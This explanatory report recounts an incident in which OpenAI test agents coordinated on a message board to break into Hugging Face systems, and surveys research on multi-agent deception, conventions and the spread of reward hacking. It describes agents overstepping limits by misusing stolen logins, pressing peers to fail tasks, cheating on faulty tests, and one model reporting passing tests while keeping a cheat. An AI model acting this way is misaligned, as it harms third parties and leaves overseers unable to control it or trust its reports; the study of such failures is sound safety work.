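On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so that others could check whether two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. A signature could expose an impostor, but it couldn't show that the sender was entitled to give orders. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

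Some confident guesses also misled the group. After two waves of restarts on the agents' machines, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the next wave came much later than predicted.

### Why agents joined the attack

Hugging Face and the investigators emphasise different motives. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares the accounts, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found that the agent appeared to be looking for reference solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found several motives in most of them:

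| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Hugging Face's explanation is therefore more incomplete than wrong. An AI model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

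The agents wanted to understand the grader because they mistakenly believed it would check how they got their answers. Most already had the correct answers, which they had obtained by cheating, and a published description of the test had led them to expect such a check. OpenAI's version did not include one, so hundreds of agents spent days on an attack that could not have improved their scores.

Most agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Controlled experiments have since tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other.

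More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. That count includes only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. It excludes any agent that read a few messages and went back to its task, so the share that didn't join is not a refusal rate.

### Agents pressed to fail their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, or agents that called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the grader would disqualify them for having seen the answer. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to wait two more hours. A recruiter told it that it had no score to lose and that the results would save hundreds, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A weighed its reluctance against "continuity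 and fairness" and decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did.

Another agent, which still had a very large budget, was told to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. The investigators could not establish how that experiment ended. "Sacrifice" was the agents' own word for failing a task and, often, ending a run early.

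The reasoning was sound except for the agents' shared, mistaken belief that they had almost nothing to lose. An agent with a 2% chance of passing gives up only 0.02 of a pass by running an experiment that ruins that chance, which is a small loss if the result might help hundreds of others. But OpenAI's grader would have accepted the answers that "poisoned" agents already had, so they were giving up an almost certain pass.

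Agents didn't always put the group first. The first agent to propose a particular kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, but cancelled minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. When another volunteer tried a different experiment and never came back, agents on the board warned everyone not to repeat it. The investigators did not notice agents deliberately relying on others' work without contributing, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

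### Refusals without a warning

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's machines and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others took part but limited what they would do. One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using login details it had no right to use.

In another case, an agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself helped with the break-in by finding some of the login details used in the attack.

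No agent tried to alert a person, not even those that objected. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, so the warning reached the agents involved but not the people who could have stopped them. Neither investigation gives a count of refusals.

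### Whether it was foreseeable

In August, the AI Village's organisers argued, admittedly with hindsight, that they could have predicted much of this from their own agents' behaviour. Those agents had appointed themselves leaders, formed teams, left notes for each other and interfered with each other's work. The organisers added that their agents had not turned to desperate methods when given impossible goals, such as reducing global suffering. They hypothesise that failure puts less pressure on Village agents because nobody rewards or selects them for success. Village agents also have an email address for asking the organisers for help, whereas OpenAI's agents had no such contact.

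The Village therefore gave good reason to expect leaders, copied ideas and confusion among agents, but much less reason to expect a break-in. Its organisers had not seen agents abandon assigned goals to gain resources for the group. OpenAI's later tests suggest that an agent's setup matters a great deal. With ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions, the tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI does not report testing a help address separately, so its effect on its own is unknown.

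In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called the findings "exactly what has been predicted". This claim is easier to defend for the general pattern of agents cooperating towards a goal their developer did not want than for details such as recruiters and mailboxes. One of the investigators did not expect so many agents or expect them to be so willing to help each other.

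Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue. In late May, another team had also seen agents using a board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. These sightings are better evidence than anything in the Village that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, because they involved its own agents and the same kind of channel.

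### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI allowed them to study the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

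The roughly 285 transcripts available at first covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. With the larger set available after the return visits, the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their data. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in obvious tests, but the investigators may have missed subtler changes.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Critics replied that a report is not independent if its subject can edit it and decide whether its authors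 get access next time. The report is too unflattering to OpenAI for a whitewash to be plausible, but readers can't check what the company withheld.

Critics also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, since the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators partly share this concern. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. This problem is more likely to affect the table of motives than the message counts or the history of the mailbox, because the table depends on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

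Agents remained active inside OpenAI's systems until 19 July, after the period under study had ended. The investigators noticed that a later group of agents had found the board and adopted the earlier group's practice of signing messages, but they did not investigate what else the later group had learned there.

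## Controlled experiments on belief, convention and copying in groups

The transcripts from July show which messages OpenAI's agents had read before they joined the attack, but not what the agents would have done without reading them. A controlled experiment can test this by having a comparison group of agents do the same task without seeing the messages.

A controlled experiment also takes many runs to estimate a rate precisely. If 42 of 84 agents cheat, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%, but if only two agents are tested and one cheats, it could be almost anything. The situation therefore has to be simple enough to run hundreds of times.

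### Which informant is lying?

Agents in a group depend on what other agents tell them, as when agents in the AI Village planned around a contact list that did not exist. In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice an unreliable informant. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on that world, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

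The listener could still identify the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. If one scout reports a clear north road while two others report a jam there, and the same scout later contradicts two others about the south road, the listener should stop relying on it. Anthropic compared the models with two fixed strategies, one that trusts every report and one that drops the liar as soon as contradictions with two other scouts show which scout it is. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the better strategy.

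The overlap made this test easier than many real cases. In the Village, for example, no other agent had its own copy of the contact list to check o3's claim against. The scripted scout also lied at a steady rate, while a real deceiver could stay honest until a lie was useful.

### Facts that only one agent holds

In Anthropic's other test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each fact that showed the other was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In groups running Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. In groups running other Claude models, this happened in 17–36% of runs, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

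Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example that shows why this is hard. Four agents must choose a place of safety. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one more fact:

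- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. But none of the four facts looks decisive alone, so an agent has little reason to mention its own.

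People also find it hard to pool facts that are split among a group. On three such tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. The gap was wider for GPT-4.1 agents, which chose correctly 23.3% of the time after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of many human studies, which found that groups spend much more of their discussion on what everyone already knows than on what only some members know.

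Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents that each held only some of the facts averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, but had not shared them all in discussion. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the tasks differed between group sizes.

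A lead agent that divides documents among subagents risks the same failure. The agents in these tests were not told that their facts differed, whereas a lead agent has made the division itself. But telling the agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 36.7%. Agents can also share a dozen facts in full much more easily than two hundred documents.

### Why general distrust does not help

An agent that ignored any claim no other agent supports would be protected from the lying scout, whose false reports nobody else confirms, but in the evacuation it would reject all four facts the group needs. An agent that believed every claim would accept those facts, but it would also accept the scout's false reports. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering trust in all claims fixes one failure and makes the other worse.

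Li and colleagues saw something similar when they told one agent in a group of four to argue against the others. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, because the dissenter kept the group from agreeing too early. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been sharing its facts well, fell from 89% to 31%.

An agent could tell the two situations apart. A lie about the north road contradicts what other scouts saw there, while the news about the dam contradicts only the conclusion the group was heading for, not anyone's facts. An agent can therefore be suspicious of the first kind of disagreement and still welcome the second. Mythos 5 did well on both tests.

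Changing the discussion procedure can improve a group's accuracy even if the models stay the same. Li and colleagues did not tell the agents that their facts differed, but had each one share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80%.

### How a group settles on a name

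Sometimes agents need to agree on something that has no right answer, such as what to call a file. Researchers study this with the naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with groups of 24 to 200 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The software pairs two agents at random, and each chooses a name, usually a letter, from the same list. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't, then sees the other's choice. An agent remembers only its last five turns and doesn't know that it belongs to a group, so it has no reason to seek agreement beyond its current partner.

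The researchers measured how the model Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M after different histories. The four agents below are invented, but in turn 2 they make the choice that Llama 3.1 nearly always made after the same first turn:

| Agent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Chance of choosing M in turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q, while B chose M | M, while C chose M | 100% |
| B | M, while A chose Q | Q, while D chose M | 85% |
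| C | M, while D chose M | M, while A chose M | 99.9% |
| D | M, while C chose M | M, while B chose Q | 16% |

A and B failed to match in turn 1, so each switched to the other's letter. C and D matched and kept theirs. In turn 3, A and C will almost certainly choose M again, and B will probably return to it. D has just failed, so it will probably try Q, but whichever agent it meets is likely to choose M. The group is close to a shared name, although no agent was trying to create one. In the real experiment, with 24 agents and ten letters, three of the four models had settled on a single letter by round 15.

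This small group might have settled on M by luck, since three of its agents started with it. But over many runs, M won more often than Q, which luck alone wouldn't explain. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in the first turn, which is no different from chance, 48.7% in the second, and 56.3% by the third.

The difference comes mostly from agents that have failed twice. Agents that, like B, chose M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 84.8% of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, agents that chose Q, then M, and failed both times would go back to Q equally often, but they did so only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, agents with two failures chose M about 70% of the time. Each extra M makes the next agent to choose M more likely to match its partner, so the imbalance grows. All four models developed this sort of bias when choosing between Q and M, although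 none showed a clear preference in its first turn.

A single agent already leans towards M, but only after a run of failures. Interacting with the group gives it that history, which a test with an empty memory leaves out. So Baronchelli went slightly too far in telling Shamim Quadir, who writes for City St George's, University of London, that "Bias doesn't always come from within".

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the training data may have included descriptions of such games, and that the models may just be reproducing the known result. When they showed the rules to a range of models, most recognised a coordination game and many predicted that the players would converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer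 that the models mistook it for a two-player game, and that sticking with the first successful letter, as the models recommended, would have stopped a whole group from agreeing. The objection weakens the claim that conventions arise spontaneously, but it doesn't explain the bias, because knowing how such games end gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q.

Conventions can also be fragile. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The number ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

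### What changes as the group grows

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "straight" and "gay". *PNAS* published the study in August 2026. With two words and a memory of five turns, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each possible history, then used these records to simulate groups without calling the model again. This let them study groups of up to a million agents, according to Quadir.

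Interaction could strengthen a model's individual preference, create one where the model had none, or reverse it. For example, Llama 3.1 agents on their own preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", a reversal that a test with five agents would not have shown.

Larger groups were also more predictable. In a pair, the first match usually decides which word wins, so luck strongly affects the result. In a group of thousands, lucky matches on the two words cancel out, while a slight preference shared by all the agents adds up. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of the runs at the smallest size shown and all of them at the largest. The size at which one word always won varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For a few combinations of model and words, large groups never reached agreement.

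The simulated choices closely matched those of live agents in the researchers' checks, but nobody has run a million live agents. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three slightly newer models in groups of 20 to 500, with a different set-up. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups.

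Real agents need shared names and formats, and OpenAI's agents created some for their mailboxes. But OpenAI's agents could read a common board and had practical reasons to prefer one format to another, while agents in the naming game see one partner's choice at a time and gain only by matching it. The game is therefore a better guide to how a hidden bias can build up than to which conventions deployed agents will adopt. It also can't show whether stronger models do better, because settling on M is no better than settling on Q.

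### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a clearly harmful habit, cheating to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design, sample size and predictions of each before running it. Vaid counts 20,111 agents, but this total includes each agent once for every round it worked, so the number of separate agents is closer to 12,000.

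Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

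When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, which showed whether the system had accepted each one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat doesn't account for the whole rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't get the sentence. The comparison between 94% and 4% has a different weakness, because the teams that stayed honest may have had problems that were harder to cheat on.

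A later experiment avoids both difficulties, because Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent would see:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% cheated |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that one agent's cheating makes others cheat.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of Luna agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat implies permission and also shows an agent how to pass a test that every honest attempt fails. A rejection removes the permission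 but leaves the method visible. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated when the system had already accepted it. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference.

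The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation but mostly did not pass to new agents through notes. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. These notes came from a single task, so memory files kept for longer might pass on more of the habit.

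### One cheater among 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. The record didn't show whether the system had accepted anything. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

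On the first problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The planted cheater can't explain most of the early cheating. In a network with 191 free agents, 11% is about 21 agents, and only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen its code, so at least 15 of the 21 had not. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests a better explanation. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Much of the cheating in the networks may have begun when agents saw honest teammates fail, and then spread.

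The contrast between 44% and 2% probably also overstates the effect of a cheating neighbour. At least 8% of the agents without a cheating neighbour cheated in that first round, so the 2% must be an average that includes conditions with less cheating. It may include a second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated. It is still plausible that cheating spreads, since the smaller experiments show directly that agents copy cheats, but how fast it spreads depends heavily on the problem.

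The set-up resembles a real deployment in that coding agents read each other's work and automated tests often decide what a project accepts. It is less typical in that every agent gets an impossible test. OpenAI's agents faced something close to that in July, when most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In ordinary projects, most tests are sound, so agents would have fewer reasons to cheat and fewer cheats to copy.

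### Do stronger models make better groups?

Newer Claude models were better at spotting the lying scout, and Mythos 5 was far ahead on the hidden-profile tasks. But Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its reasoning ability reliably predicted how well its groups shared facts. GPT-5 groups did little better than groups of the much smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

Some older models failed to help each other even when helping carried no penalty. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required pieces of information held by others, and told them to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups running OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of what perfect cooperation would achieve, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When the software answered every request automatically, o3 rose to 95%, so it could do the tasks but wasn't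 sharing what it knew. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, but with only eight models, their data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one.

A larger comparison, of 18 models from 2026, finds that more capable models are better at most kinds of teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) put each model in a small team with a scripted teammate that caused a problem, and scored the model only on tasks it could solve alone. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of the tests of sharing and seeking information, compared with 30% for models with downloadable weights. But models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points out of 100 in their overall teamwork scores.

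Stronger models did worse at handling conflict. Two teammates had to divide supplies in the way that was worth most to both combined. The leading models always found the best split when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. They found it 84% of the time with a reasonable teammate, but only 14% of the time when the teammate pressed for a worse split and threatened to leave. In those cases, they usually asked what the teammate needed, then gave in. The deals they accepted were still worth 95% of the best one on average, but the same readiness to give in could do more damage when a teammate wants something harmful. In these tests, the leading models nearly always refused unsafe requests.

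A team's structure also affects how well it performs. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared eight models on simulated wildfire tasks. A better team structure helped the models by broadly similar proportions, and the medium-sized Gemma and Qwen models did better than larger ones such as GPT-5.4.

Copying seems to depend more on the particular model than on its general strength. In Vaid's study, GPT-5.6 Luna copied a single accepted cheat more often than the much older GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.6 Terra copied it less often. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

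Opus 5.5 was less reliable when it took over work that already contained a cheat, which suggests that an agent may pass on a cheat it wouldn't write itself. Wu and colleagues had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had done something wrong. In one coding task, Opus 5.5 recognised that a test was faulty, called it a typo, kept the line of code that cheated, and reported that all the tests passed. The leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code.
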